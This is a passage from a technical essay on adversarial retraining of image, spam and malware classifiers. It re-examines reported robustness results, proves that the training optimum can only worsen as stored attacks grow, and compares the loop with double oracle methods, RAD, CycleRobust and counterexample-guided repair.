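1. Take an image that fools the classifier when there is no noise. The wrong class has a higher score than the right one.
2. Add independent noise of the same kind to both scores. The noise is as likely to favour one class as the other.
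3. The right class therefore comes out ahead at most half of the time.

Carlini-Wagner examples made against the noiseless MNIST classifier fool it 99.97% of the time. The noisy classifier should therefore label at most about 50% of them correctly. An attacker who has the model's weights can produce these examples by leaving out the noise during the search.

In the reported experiment, the attack instead ran against the noisy outputs. By the same argument, accuracy could be 93.60% only if at most about 13% of the resulting images fooled the underlying classifier. The search probably accepted changes that worked once through a lucky draw of noise, then failed on a new draw. The average change was 1.49, almost the same as the 1.51 needed without noise, so the attack wasn't making larger changes to allow for the noise.

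Nguyen and colleagues tested an attacker who averages the logits over many queries to cancel the noise. Accuracy was 95.14% with 500 queries per image and 82.07% with 5,000. Averaging 5,000 draws removes nearly all of the noise, so this attack should have done about as well as one on the noiseless classifier. Yet at most about 36% of the images it produced can have fooled the noiseless classifier. The high accuracies therefore reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial examples, a form of gradient masking, more than a lack of them. The fall from 94.2% to 79.3% may likewise mean that the search worked better against the later networks rather than that those networks were more vulnerable.

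### Training on two attacks together

The lemma for several attacks predicts what happens when a defender adds an attack to the training set, and Nguyen and Sinha tested that prediction in the October 2017 version. On MNIST, a sanitising network trained on FGSM examples alone reached 18.38% accuracy under a fresh FGSM attack. When they trained it on FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples together, that accuracy rose to 87.47%.

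The experiments also tested the jointly trained network on an attack kept out of training: the paper's own method, ALN, which trains a neural network to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones. Accuracy under ALN was 84.67%. This is the best evidence in either version that protection can extend beyond the attacks used in training, though it comes from one extra attack on one easy dataset.

It is less clear why the second attack helped so much against the first. The Carlini-Wagner examples may have exposed errors that FGSM also exploits. But adding an attack also adds another full set of training examples, and the larger training set alone could have helped. Separating the two explanations would require comparing joint training with training on an equally large set of only FGSM examples.

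On CIFAR-10, adding an attack had the opposite effect:

| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.80% | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner and FGSM | 59.89% | 59% |

The network trained with the extra attack was less accurate against an attack that both networks had trained on. Almost all of this drop comes from errors on unmodified images. At least 1,791 of the 10,000 unmodified test images were labelled correctly before the addition and incorrectly after it, which again violates premise 1. Of the images that each network labelled correctly when unmodified, about 96% stayed correct under attack before the addition and 98% after it.

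Nguyen and Sinha blame the network's low capacity. This is plausible, since the network had to undo two very different kinds of change without disturbing ordinary photographs, but they did not test a larger network on the same task. True robustness was at most 75% before adding FGSM and at most 59% after. Because both figures are upper estimates, they do not prove that robustness fell, but they don't support a steady increase either.

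### The same test in two versions

Both versions include one-round tests on MNIST, with very different results:

| Attack used in training | Test | October 2017 | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Unmodified images | 83.11% | 96.77% |
| FGSM | Fresh FGSM | 18.38% | 13.75% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Fresh Carlini-Wagner | 91.00% | 0.14% |

The higher clean accuracy in the expanded version fits the premise about capacity, because a deeper network should be better able to leave ordinary images intact. The Carlini-Wagner result counts against that premise, because if the earlier network really had removed most of the errors this attack can reach, a deeper one should have been able to do the same.

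More likely, the attack's search failed in 2017. The Carlini-Wagner method sets no upper limit on the size of the change, so it could even replace a 3 with a picture of an 8. A working search should therefore succeed on almost every image, whether or not the classifier is robust. An accuracy of 91.00% means that the search found no successful change for most images, and the 75% and 59% on CIFAR-10 are doubtful for the same reason. The 0.14% in the expanded version is what a working attack should produce, so it is also weak evidence about robustness.

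For an attack with no limit on how much it can change an input, the useful measurement is the size of the change it needs. The expanded version reports an average of 3.5 for the MNIST classifier protected by the sanitising network. For the undefended classifier, it reports 1.51 in one table and 5.77 in another. The network therefore more than doubled the required change relative to 1.51, but made the attack easier relative to 5.77.

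In the abstract of the GameSec chapter, Nguyen and colleagues mention both defences and both datasets but not ALN. The direct evidence on adding an attack to the training set is still the two results from October 2017: a large gain on MNIST and a loss on CIFAR-10.

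## Which quantities rise steadily under retraining

Over five rounds against FGSM, the MNIST classifier of Nguyen and colleagues became more accurate under attack every time, but its accuracy on unmodified images fell in four of the five rounds. Whether retraining is "monotonic" therefore depends on what one measures. The word could mean any of the following:

- The misclassified region M shrinks, so that the new errors are a subset of the old ones.
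- Robustness, 1 − P(E), rises.
- Accuracy under a particular attack rises.
- The training optimum, which is the lowest loss that any model can reach on the stored attacks, moves in one direction.
- The best model found so far improves.

The lemmas concern M and robustness. Experiments usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which can rise while robustness falls.

### Errors, robustness and accuracy under attack

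The table compares the original classifier from the interval example with four possible results of retraining, again with ε = 0.1. The attack in the third column can only increase an input, and it finds an error whenever an increase of at most ε would cause one.

| Misclassified region | Accuracy | Accuracy under the attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] (before retraining) | 80% | 70% | 60% |
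| [0.4, 0.45] and [0.55, 0.6] | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| The points 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| [0, 0.05] and [0.5, 0.6] | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Five intervals of length 0.01, centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 95% | 45.5% | 0% |

Correcting every error between 0.45 and 0.55 halves M but leaves E unchanged, because an attacker can still reach an error from anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. E is also unchanged if only the points 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 remain misclassified. Accuracy is then 100%, because three single points have probability zero, but robustness is still 60%. In both cases M strictly shrinks and the classifier makes no new errors, as the lemmas require, but robustness does not improve.

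The other two results involve new errors. With M = [0, 0.05] ∪ [0.5, 0.6], the classifier is more accurate on unmodified inputs and under the attack, but its robustness falls to 55%. The attack cannot subtract, so it misses the inputs just above 0.05 that an attacker able to subtract could move into an error. The five short intervals, like the spread-out errors described earlier, leave every input within reach of an error.

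Something similar happens to real networks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 against fresh FGSM examples, which is standard adversarial training without a store of past examples. Partway through, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack was just as misleading, rising to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model.

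Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one update). Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. Along this line, the model lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

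Pan attributes the result to gradient masking, meaning that the single-step search stopped finding damaging changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Retraining on accumulated examples from a weak attack carries the same risk. The store of examples would also stop growing because the attack would find nothing new to add, and the defender could mistake this for success.

### Added attacks and rounds

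"Monotonic" is also ambiguous unless we specify what changes between measurements. Nguyen and colleagues use "monotonic improvement" to mean improvement as the number of attacks increases, but their lemma about good memory compares successive rounds, in which the attacks can stay the same.

The effect of adding rounds and the effect of adding attacks need separate evidence. The five rounds against FGSM used only one attack, so they cannot show whether a second would have helped. The October 2017 CIFAR-10 test, in which accuracy fell after FGSM was added, compared two training sets and cannot show whether further rounds would have restored accuracy. A defender who adds a new attack in every round changes both the number of rounds and the set of attacks, and needs a control run without the new attacks to separate their effects.

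### The training optimum can only get worse

One quantity does move in a single direction whatever the network or the data. Let L(θ, a) be the average loss of model θ under attack a, and let S be the set of stored attacks. The training optimum is

v(S) = minimum over θ of the maximum over a in S of L(θ, a)

This is the smallest worst-case loss that any available model can achieve on the stored attacks. Suppose the defender adds an attack, so that S grows to a larger set T:

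1. T contains every attack in S. For any model, the worst loss over T is therefore at least as high as the worst loss over S.
2. Take the model that does best on T. Its worst loss over T is v(T), so its worst loss over S is at most v(T).
3. No model has a worst loss over S below v(S). Hence v(S) ≤ v(T).

The same argument holds if T contains every allowed attack, meaning every way of assigning a permitted change to each input. Then v(T) is the lowest achievable worst-case risk, so v(S) can never exceed it.

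As the store grows, the best possible result on it gets worse or stays the same, because the model has to withstand more attacks at once. This trend is monotonic, but in the opposite direction from the one a defender hopes for. A rising training loss therefore doesn't mean that retraining has failed, and we can't tell from v(S) alone whether the current model is safer than the last.

In this argument, an "attack" can be either a fixed collection of stored examples or a method, such as PGD, that is run again on each model. If S is a set of stored examples, it grows with every round, so v(S) rises or stays the same. If S is a list of methods, v(S) changes only when the defender adds a method, not when the same methods are repeated for another round.

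The argument assumes that the model in every round comes from the same set, because a larger network could lower the optimum. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum. If training always ends within η of the optimum instead, the recorded worst loss can fall between rounds, but by no more than η.

Robust optimisation, the study of designs that must work under uncertain conditions, has long used the same loop. It solves the problem for a few scenarios, finds the worst scenario for the solution, adds it and solves again. *Approaches for Biobjective Integer Linear Robust Optimization* (2023) lists half a dozen names for the procedure, including the cutting-plane method and scenario relaxation, and gives the inequality that governs it:

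optimum on the stored scenarios ≤ true optimum ≤ true worst case of the current solution

The left-hand side cannot fall as the loop proceeds. The right-hand side can go up or down.

The rise can be large. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) designed an array of 40 antennas to suppress signals from unwanted directions. With every antenna exactly in place, the best design had a gain of 0.00259 in those directions. When each coordinate could be off by up to 0.03 wavelengths, the lowest achievable worst-case gain was 0.212, about 80 times as high. But the first design was extremely sensitive to position errors, whereas the robust design performed about equally well anywhere in the permitted range.

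### Four models and three attacks

The optimum and the true worst case can behave differently, as in this small example. The defender chooses among four models, and the attacker chooses one of three attacks to use on all inputs. The table gives each model's loss under each attack.

| Model | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
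| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The defender starts with A. In each round, they find the attack that does the most damage to the current model, add it to the store, and switch to the model with the lowest worst-case loss on the stored attacks.

| Round | Stored attacks | Model chosen | Worst loss on the store | True worst case | Lowest true worst case so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
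| 0 | None | A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | a₁ | B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | a₁, a₂ | C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | a₁, a₂, a₃ | D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The optimum on the store rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, as it must. The true worst case goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9 before dropping to 0.4. A defender who can run only two rounds ends up with C, which is worse than the starting model, A. Testing on the store doesn't reveal this, because C handles both stored attacks at least as well as A does. C is weak against a₃, which was fairly harmless to A. The lemmas exclude this case by assuming that retraining causes no new errors.

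Here the loop finds the best single model because every choice is exact and there are only three attacks to discover.

The example also makes accumulated retraining look better than it should, because it minimises the worst loss over the stored attacks, whereas accumulated retraining normally minimises the average. If the defender gives the stored attacks equal weight, the first two rounds still select B and then C. Once all three attacks are stored, B has the lowest average loss, about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for A, 0.40 for D and 0.43 for C, so the defender goes back to B. The most damaging attack on B is a₂, which is already in the store, so the loop stops. The final worst case is 0.6, higher than the original 0.5, even though the store contains every possible attack.

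Averaging also removes the guarantee that the minimum loss never falls as the store grows. Adding a fourth attack that causes no loss to any model would lower the minimum average loss from 0.27 to 0.20. The minimum total loss over the store still cannot fall, as long as losses are never negative.

### When both sides keep a store

Game theorists have studied a similar loop in which both players collect strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A player may use a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several strategies with fixed probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could win by playing the best reply to the other, and in a zero-sum game it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

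The double oracle algorithm looks for an equilibrium in rounds:

1. Give each player a small store of strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game in which both players may use only their stored strategies.
3. For each player, find the strategy in the full game that does best against the opponent's part of that equilibrium, and add it to the store.
4. Return to step 2. Stop when neither player has a better reply to add.

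The algorithm eventually reaches an equilibrium in any finite game, but it may get worse on the way. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a three-strategy game. The paper's figures fit these payoffs: strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and every other pairing is a draw.

Both players start with strategy 1. Each could win one point by switching to strategy 2, so exploitability is 2. Both add strategy 2, and in the game restricted to these two strategies, the only equilibrium is for both to always play strategy 2. Each could then win two points by switching to strategy 3, so exploitability rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 reduces it to zero. In a larger version with nine strategies, McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability rose in every round except the last.

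Testing against only the stored strategies would not have revealed the rise. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) splits full exploitability into exploitability by stored strategies and the additional amount due to strategies not yet discovered. After strategy 2 enters the game, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. Similarly, Model C in the earlier example has a loss of 0.2 on the stored attacks but 0.9 in its true worst case.

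Anytime double oracle, which McAleer and colleagues introduced, changes step 2. Each player can still use only stored strategies, but chooses the mixture that does best against an opponent who may play any strategy. In the three-strategy game, the best mixture of the first two strategies plays strategy 1 two-thirds of the time and strategy 2 one-third. An opponent then wins two-thirds of a point on average with either strategy 2 or strategy 3, so exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 instead of rising to 4.

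McAleer and colleagues proved that exploitability never increases under this algorithm. A player's guaranteed payoff is

maximum over mixtures of stored strategies of the minimum over all opposing strategies

Adding a strategy to the defender's store gives the defender more mixtures to choose from, while the attacker can still do anything, so the maximum cannot fall. By similar reasoning, the training optimum cannot improve for the defender as the store of attacks grows, because the defender could already choose any model.

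In both double oracle and accumulated retraining, a defender prepares for known opponents and then meets a new one. The defender's choice may be the best reply to the known opponents and still be more exploitable than its previous choice. But double oracle limits the defender to a list of stored strategies, while retraining can in principle choose any setting of the network's weights. Double oracle also lets the defender randomize among those strategies, while retraining normally produces a single model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

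A random mixture of models can have a lower worst-case loss than any model in it. In the four-model example, suppose the defender uses A with probability 62.5% and B otherwise, and the attacker must choose an attack before the draw. The average loss is 0.35 under a₁ and a₂ and lower under a₃, so the worst case is better than that of any single model, including D. Adding C with suitable probabilities lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.32. The guarantee for anytime double oracle therefore applies to a defender who keeps all the earlier models and randomises among them, which is a different defence from replacing each model with the next.

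A few defences work this way. The method in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) trains one classifier with adversarial training and a second on adversarial examples made against the first, then picks between them at random. The mixture was more accurate under attack than the single adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. As usual, these accuracies are upper estimates.

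Finding the best mixture is harder, because the defender has to know how each candidate fares against every allowed attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an algorithm with a convergence guarantee, but it relies on a subroutine that finds nearly the most damaging attack. Finding the most damaging attack exactly is usually NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. McAleer and colleagues show theoretically that if an approximate search comes within ε′ of the best result in each round, exploitability can rise by up to 2ε′ per round.

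Their version for neural networks has no such guarantee, though exploitability rarely rose in their experiments. The neural-network version of ordinary double oracle did much worse, repeatedly becoming more exploitable in one test game and taking roughly five million episodes of play to match a randomly initialised player. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) describes such increases as frequent when neural networks learn the replies.

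A procedure that is certain to reach equilibrium can still take too long to be useful. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this with a game in which two players each name a number below 2ᵏ. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to any number is the next one up, so double oracle climbs one step at a time and needs a number of rounds proportional to 2ᵏ on average from a random start. The game can still be described with a number of states proportional to k, because the players can announce their numbers one binary digit at a time.

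With k = 20 there are about a million numbers, and the climb takes at least 350,000 rounds on average. The stores grow in every round, but if both players start at 0, exploitability stays at 4 until they reach the top, because each could always win two points by going one higher. It then drops to zero. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes another variant and likewise proves that it finishes in finitely many rounds given exact best replies, but describes a useful bound on the number of rounds as difficult to obtain for games in general.

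A guarantee that holds at equilibrium may not hold in earlier rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats the search for harmful prompts as a zero-sum game between an attacking and a defending language model. It proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a bare refusal earns a reward of zero, so a defender facing a negative reward on some prompt would do better to refuse. The theorem does not limit how unsafe the defender may be before equilibrium, or show that each round improves on the last.

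### Keeping the best model so far

Without mixtures, the rule behind anytime double oracle is that the defender keeps every model and uses the one with the lowest worst-case loss. In the four-model example, the defender would stay with A through the first two rounds and replace it with D in the third. The worst-case loss would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. This sequence can never rise, whatever training produces, because the defender rejects any model that is worse than the current best.

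Boyd recommends the same approach for an optimisation method in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method*. The method's successive solutions do not steadily improve, so one should record the best solution and the highest lower bound found so far. When the best solution's value is within a chosen tolerance of that bound, the solution is provably that close to optimal. In the four-model example, the lower and upper bounds are 0.2 and 0.5 after two rounds, and both are 0.4 after three.

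Neither bound is usually available for a neural network, because the lower one requires the true minimum of the training problem and the upper one requires a perfect attack. Mutapcic and Boyd warn that an approximate search underestimates the worst case, which can end the loop too early. In practice the defender keeps the model that scores best under the attacks they run, so the guarantee covers only that score. In the interval example, a defender who measures accuracy under the attack that can only add would replace the original classifier with the less robust one that errs on [0, 0.05] and [0.5, 0.6].

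The guarantee also requires the test to stay the same. A defender who has tested only a₁ and a₂ would keep C, with a measured worst-case loss of 0.2. When they add a₃ to the test and score the stored models again, C's worst-case loss becomes 0.9, and A is the best of the first three at 0.5. The best measured loss has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 although no model has changed. Old models are worth keeping, since a new attack may reverse their ranking.

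Keeping the best checkpoint, or saved version of the network, helps a great deal in standard adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks against PGD and measured the error rate on attacked test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images continued to fall. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Using the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint recovered the lost 8.2 points and matched the 43.4% reported for a more elaborate training method. The best-checkpoint figures are slightly optimistic, because the same test images were used to choose the checkpoint and to measure its error.

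Researchers now routinely choose checkpoints by their accuracy under a PGD attack on separate validation images, but this doesn't reliably identify a robust model. Pan trained the same fast method from four random starting points and kept the checkpoint from each run with the best validation score under ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks, two of the chosen models averaged 50.67% accuracy. The other two runs had collapsed, and their chosen models owed their validation scores to gradient masking. The average AutoAttack accuracy across all four models was 29.1%.

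Pan's remedy tracks the best validation score so far and resets the weights to their running average if the current score drops more than 8 points below it. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. However, the threshold left little margin for error. With a threshold of 10 points, one of the same runs reset one epoch later, when the running average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%. The remedy also works only if the validation attack detects the collapse. In one other run of the method, the validation score stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

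## Conditions under which accumulated retraining provably succeeds

If a defender always keeps the model that has scored best on their own test, the kept model's score never falls, but it may stay low. Some versions of accumulated retraining have stronger guarantees, which either cover the model on which the process stops or limit the total number of attacks that can succeed during retraining. These guarantees do not imply that every round improves the model.

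### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

Li and colleagues called their retraining loop RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". They had spam filters in mind, so they assumed that attackers change only malicious inputs, and only to make them look harmless. For a model with weights β and a malicious training example x, the attack O(β, x) returns the altered version an attacker would send, or x itself if no alteration is worthwhile. RAD stops when a round of attacks produces only examples already in the store.

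The defender wants a low adversarial risk on the training data, which is the total loss after attackers have responded to the model:

adversarial risk of β = loss on the benign examples + loss on O(β, x) for every malicious example x

The training loss is the total loss on the original data and the store. (Both quantities also include the same penalty for large weights, which does not affect the argument.) Li and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 holds that when RAD stops, the training loss is at least as high as the lowest adversarial risk that any model could achieve. The proof is short:

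1. Let β be the final model. Since RAD has stopped, O(β, x) is already in the training set for every malicious example x.
2. The training loss of β therefore includes its loss on every benign example and on every O(β, x). It also includes other terms, such as the loss on older attacks, and none of these is negative.
3. Without the other terms, what remains is the adversarial risk of β. So this risk is no higher than the training loss.
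4. The lowest achievable adversarial risk is no higher than the adversarial risk of β.

Step 3 is more useful than the proposition itself because it applies to the model the defender actually has, even if training did not reach the minimum. If the final model makes no mistakes on the original data or the store, the attack fails on every training example.

If the model makes mistakes, the bound can be loose. Suppose the store holds 20 altered versions of each malicious email, and the final model misses all 21 versions of three emails, including the originals. The training loss then counts 63 mistakes, although an attacker can get only three emails through.

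The guarantee requires the defender to keep every stored example at full weight. Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes or reweights examples to restore the original balance between malicious and benign data. Deleting the example that currently fools the model invalidates step 2. If each stored example has only a tenth of its full weight, the adversarial risk can be up to ten times the training loss.

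The extra copies of the original data that Nguyen, Wang and Sinha used preserve the bound on the total loss because they only add nonnegative terms. However, FGSM still often succeeded after five rounds, so their loop was far from the stopping point that the proposition requires.

RAD is certain to stop if the attack can return only finitely many different inputs, since every round except the last adds at least one new input. The number of possible inputs can still be very large. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 30 yes-or-no features described each email, which allows about a billion versions. With continuous features there is no limit, and RAD might run forever. The double oracle algorithm has a similar weakness. In practice, however, RAD stopped after the 5 to 20 rounds mentioned earlier.

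On the emails with 30 features, Li and colleagues also compared RAD with an algorithm that minimises adversarial risk directly. RAD did nearly as well and ran much faster. It also worked with 2,000 features, while the direct method could not handle more than about 30. In these 2016 experiments, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training on unmodified data.

Proposition 3.1 covers only attackers who do what O does. If real attackers search harder than the defender did, they may find changes that the store does not contain. Li and colleagues derived a weaker bound for an approximate search that alters one feature at a time and restarts from L random points. Let B be the number of malicious examples and p_L the probability that the search misses the attacker's best option on any one of them. With probability at least 1 − p, the bound on the number of mistakes rises by no more than

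δ = B·p_L + ½ · (√(ln²p − 8·B·p_L·ln p) − ln p)

With 1,000 malicious examples and 95% confidence, δ is about 19 mistakes at a miss rate of 1% and about 126 at a miss rate of 10%.

In the experiments, the miss rate fell quickly as the number of restarts grew. But a defender without an exact method can estimate the miss rate only by comparing searches, and the estimate will be too low if all the searches miss the same error.

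The proof also considers the last round in isolation, which is too optimistic, since RAD may stop because the search did badly in that round. Over 20 rounds, the probability that the bound fails can therefore be as high as 20p instead of p. The paper does not include this correction.

### A limit on the number of successful attacks

RAD's guarantee covers only the training data, and its loop may take impractically long to stop. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) addressed both problems by placing a stricter condition on the learner.

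The results apply to models with two labels. Each input has a set of permitted changes, which can be any set, such as all changes to an image that a person would not notice. The defender does not need to know this set if it has a perfect attack, which finds a permitted change that fools the model whenever one exists. Most of the results also assume that at least one of the available models withstands every permitted change.

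For example, suppose the inputs are the integers 1 to 1,024 and there are 1,024 available models, one for each threshold t. Model t labels inputs 1 to t positive and the rest negative. One model labels every input correctly, and an attacker may replace any input with another that has the same correct label.

One defender starts with threshold 1 and, after each successful attack, moves it just far enough to correct the error. If the right threshold is 1,024, an attacker can succeed at position 2, then at position 3, and so on, 1,023 times in all. A more efficient defender lists all the thresholds consistent with the attacks so far and uses the middle one. Each successful attack rules out at least half the list, so at most 10 attacks can succeed.

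The slow defender meets the conditions for steady improvement exactly, because every round removes an error and none adds one. The fast defender does not. If the right threshold is 600 and the defender starts at 512, the model is wrong on 88 positions, from 513 to 600. A successful attack at 513 moves the threshold to 768. The model is now wrong on 168 positions, from 601 to 768, all of which it had labelled correctly before. Retraining that makes new errors along the way can still finish about a hundred times sooner than retraining that never does.

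The number 10 is the Littlestone dimension of this set of models. The term comes from online learning, in which a learner labels one input at a time, finds out the correct label and updates its model. An opponent chooses the inputs and can declare a guess wrong as long as at least one model in the set agrees with all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the number of mistakes this opponent can force on the best possible learner. For a finite set of N models, d is at most log₂N, because the learner can follow the majority of the remaining models and discard at least half of them after each mistake.

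Every successful attack is a mistake by the learner, so a defender who uses the best online learner suffers at most d successful attacks in total, as Montasser and colleagues point out. The bound holds even if the attacker is imperfect or changes methods at any time. But the defender must notice each successful attack, learn the correct label and update the model before the next one. The theorem also does not limit when the attacks occur, so a model that has gone a year without a successful attack may still have errors.

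No defender can do much better in the threshold example. Montasser and colleagues proved that for some sets of permitted changes, an attacker can succeed at least five times against any learner, even one that knows the data distribution.

### CycleRobust

A defender who wants a robust model before releasing it can run the attacks in advance. CycleRobust, Montasser and colleagues' simplest algorithm, does this with a perfect attack and an online learner that changes its model only after a mistake:

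1. Start with an empty store and the learner's initial model.
2. Run the attack on the first training example. If it succeeds, store the result with the correct label and update the model immediately.
3. Do the same for each of the other training examples, always attacking the current model.
4. If any attack succeeded during this pass, start another pass. Otherwise, stop.

The store holds at most d examples, because each one is a mistake by the learner, and the learner makes at most d mistakes. So at most d passes include a successful attack, and the pass after them has none. The final model is correct on every training example under every permitted change.

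Theorem 1 extends this to new inputs. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the guarantee fails:

worst-case risk ≤ 2 · (d·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2d)

For the 1,024 thresholds, with 95% confidence, an attacker can succeed on at most 3.4% of new inputs with 1,000 training examples and at most 0.34% with 10,000.

The proof uses the fact that very few training examples influence the final model:

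1. The learner changes only after a successful attack, so the final model depends on at most d training examples. The others could be removed without changing it.
2. Divide the training set into 2d equal groups. The influential examples lie in at most d of these, so at least half of the training set had no influence on the model. Yet the model withstood every attack on those examples, as if they were a test set.
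3. If the worst-case risk were above ε, the probability of passing such a test would be at most (1 − ε) to the power m/2. There are fewer than 4ᵈ ways to choose which d groups contain the influential examples. The probability of being misled is therefore below 4ᵈ · (1 − ε)^(m/2).
4. Setting a slightly larger expression, 4ᵈ · e^(−εm/2), equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound of the stated form.

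Nguyen and colleagues needed their attacks to cover the whole misclassified region, but in CycleRobust the attack has to find only one error at a time, because the defender repeats the attack until it confirms that no errors remain within reach of the training examples.

A defender can also combine several perfect attacks, each for a different set of permitted changes, by running them one after another. If any attack succeeds, its result goes into the store. If all fail, the model is safe against every change in the combined set. This is the closest provable counterpart to the claim that adding attacks makes a model more robust. Combining more attacks makes each pass longer but doesn't change the limit of d successful attacks. However, the guarantee now requires a single available model that withstands all the permitted changes, and after an attack is added, there may be no such model.

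### Which models meet the condition?

Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite Littlestone dimension d is necessary as well as sufficient. If d is infinite, no algorithm can learn robustly from a perfect attack for every possible set of permitted changes.

This excludes some very simple models, such as a threshold that can be any real number between 0 and 1. An opponent can always choose an input between the highest known positive and the lowest known negative and declare the learner's guess wrong. So d is infinite, even though a learner can estimate the threshold accurately from ordinary data. Linear classifiers and neural networks with real-valued weights can represent all of these thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite too.

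Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of possible models is finite. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 settings, so d is at most 32 million. A limit of 32 million successful attacks is of little use, and the majority-vote learner that achieves it would have to keep track of all those settings. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training protects against future attacks, and they described their own methods as "perhaps not easily implementable".

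The guarantees also weaken if no available model is perfectly robust. One of the paper's algorithms then produces a model whose worst-case risk is at most twice the lowest possible, plus a small error. If the best available model is vulnerable on 30% of inputs, the resulting model is only guaranteed to be vulnerable on no more than about 60%. Another algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best model's risk but has to try every subset of the training data, and 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets.

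A defender who knows all the permitted changes can avoid the online learner. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, did this by training an ordinary learner repeatedly on reweighted data and combining the resulting models by majority vote. The number of training runs grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of permitted changes per input, and they proved that some dependence on the logarithm is unavoidable.

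Suppose an attacker may raise, lower or leave alone each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. There are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible results, but the base-2 logarithm of this number is only about 1,243. The algorithm is still impractical, because it adds every permitted altered image to the training set.

### Guarantees for imperfect attacks

Montasser and colleagues run an imperfect attack such as PGD on one new training example after another and update the model after each successful attack. They stop when (1/ε) · ln(d/δ) attacks in a row have failed against the current model. With d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 530 attacks. With 95% confidence, the attack then succeeds on at most 1% of new inputs.

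This guarantee covers only the attack used in training, which may make random choices but must not change. In the threshold example, suppose the attack tries only positions 1 to 400 and the right threshold is 600. This attack never succeeds against model 512. But an attacker who tries every position can replace any of the 600 positive inputs with position 513, which the model gets wrong. If all positions are equally likely, the model is vulnerable on 59% of inputs.

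In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) found something similar when they retrained Android malware detectors in rounds, much as in RAD. Some attacks altered only the numerical features that represent an app, while others altered the app itself. Retraining on altered features gave little or no protection against altered apps, and the gap between detectors retrained in these two ways reached 96%. Retraining on one attack that altered apps did sometimes protect against others of the same kind.

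### Counterexample-guided repair

Engineers use a similar loop to make neural networks meet safety requirements, for example in collision-avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft. A requirement specifies what the output must be like for every input in some region. A counterexample is an input that violates it. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when this process is certain to end. It has three steps:

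1. Among all the weights that meet the requirement on every stored counterexample, choose those with the best performance.
2. Search the region for the input that violates the requirement most.
3. If there is one, store it and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

This method treats stored examples as strict constraints, whereas RAD adds them to the training loss. The search in step 2 uses a verifier, a program that acts as a perfect attack because it always finds a counterexample if one exists.

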